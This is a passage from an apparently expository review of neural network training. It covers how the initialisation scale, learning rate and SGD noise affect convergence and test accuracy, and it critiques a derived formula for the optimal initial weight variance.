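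In the rich regime, the largest T at which training converged was proportional to

c^((D−1)/(D+1))

for a network with D hidden layers, and the best T shrank in the same proportion. With five hidden layers, dividing c by 1,000 divides both by 100.

This rule depends on how the experimenter writes the loss. Sclocchi and colleagues in effect divided the loss by c. Without that division, the same updates require a learning rate 1/c times as large, so the largest usable rate is proportional to c^(−2/L), where L = D + 1 is the number of weight layers. Atanasov and colleagues found the same exponent for the best learning rate at small c. Lowering c at a fixed learning rate can therefore make training diverge if the loss is divided by c, or make it too slow if it isn't, and either problem could make a small scale look harmful.

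A badly chosen learning rate can affect test accuracy more than the multiplier c does. Nam and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at three learning rates, and all three runs fitted the training set perfectly. Test accuracy was 66.3% at a rate of 0.005, 78.3% at 0.05 and 74.5% at 0.2. The twelve-point difference between the best and worst rates is about twice the gain Yeom and colleagues got by tuning c.

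Sclocchi and colleagues tuned both c and T and found the lowest test error in the rich regime, both for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and for a fully connected one on MNIST. Geiger and colleagues had found lazy training better for fully connected networks on MNIST. Their experiment used gradient descent without SGD noise, so noise may have helped the rich networks in the later study. But the two studies also used different labels, depths and amounts of data, any of which could explain the conflict.

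The experiments also show that SGD noise, which acts like a smaller initialisation scale in diagonal linear networks, does not always do so in other networks. In the lazy convolutional network, lowering the scale c and raising the noise level T both moved the network out of the lazy regime, but lowering c reduced the test error while raising T increased it. With more training data, the error eventually fell again as T approached its largest stable value.

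### A formula for the best initial variance

*Optimal Initialization Scale for Neural Networks with Locally Quadratic Loss Landscapes* (Horii and Has, 2025) derives an optimal initial variance for SGD. It assumes a small learning rate, gradient noise with the same variance σ² in every direction, and a loss that is quadratic around a deep minimum. Under these assumptions, the weights settle into a stable distribution around that minimum.

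Their bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is never negative. Applying it to the settled distribution and the initial one shows that the average final training loss is at most

(ησ²/2B) [(K/2) ln(2πσ₀²) + E‖W‖²/(2σ₀²) + constant],

where K is the number of weights, σ₀² is their initial variance and E‖W‖² is the average sum of squared weights after training. The bound is lowest at

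σ₀² = E‖W‖²/K,

so the initial variance should equal the mean squared weight at the end of training.

The derivation does not show that this choice of σ₀² gives the lowest loss, because the settled distribution in the model does not depend on the initial weights. The average final loss is therefore the same for every σ₀², and changing σ₀² only makes the bound tighter or looser. For example, a single weight w with loss aw²/2 has an average final loss of a/2 times the settled variance, whatever its initial variance. The formula also concerns training loss rather than generalisation, and using it requires knowing the size of the trained weights in advance.

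The experiments gave mixed support. In a three-layer network on MNIST, a standard deviation of 0.15 nearly met the condition and gave lower loss and higher accuracy than He initialisation. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, He initialisation did best of those tested and also nearly met the condition. The predicted relation did not appear in VGG. Every run used a learning rate of 0.0001, so the best scale on MNIST may have done well partly because it suited that rate. Horii and Has attribute the departures from their theory at the smallest scales to vanishing gradients.
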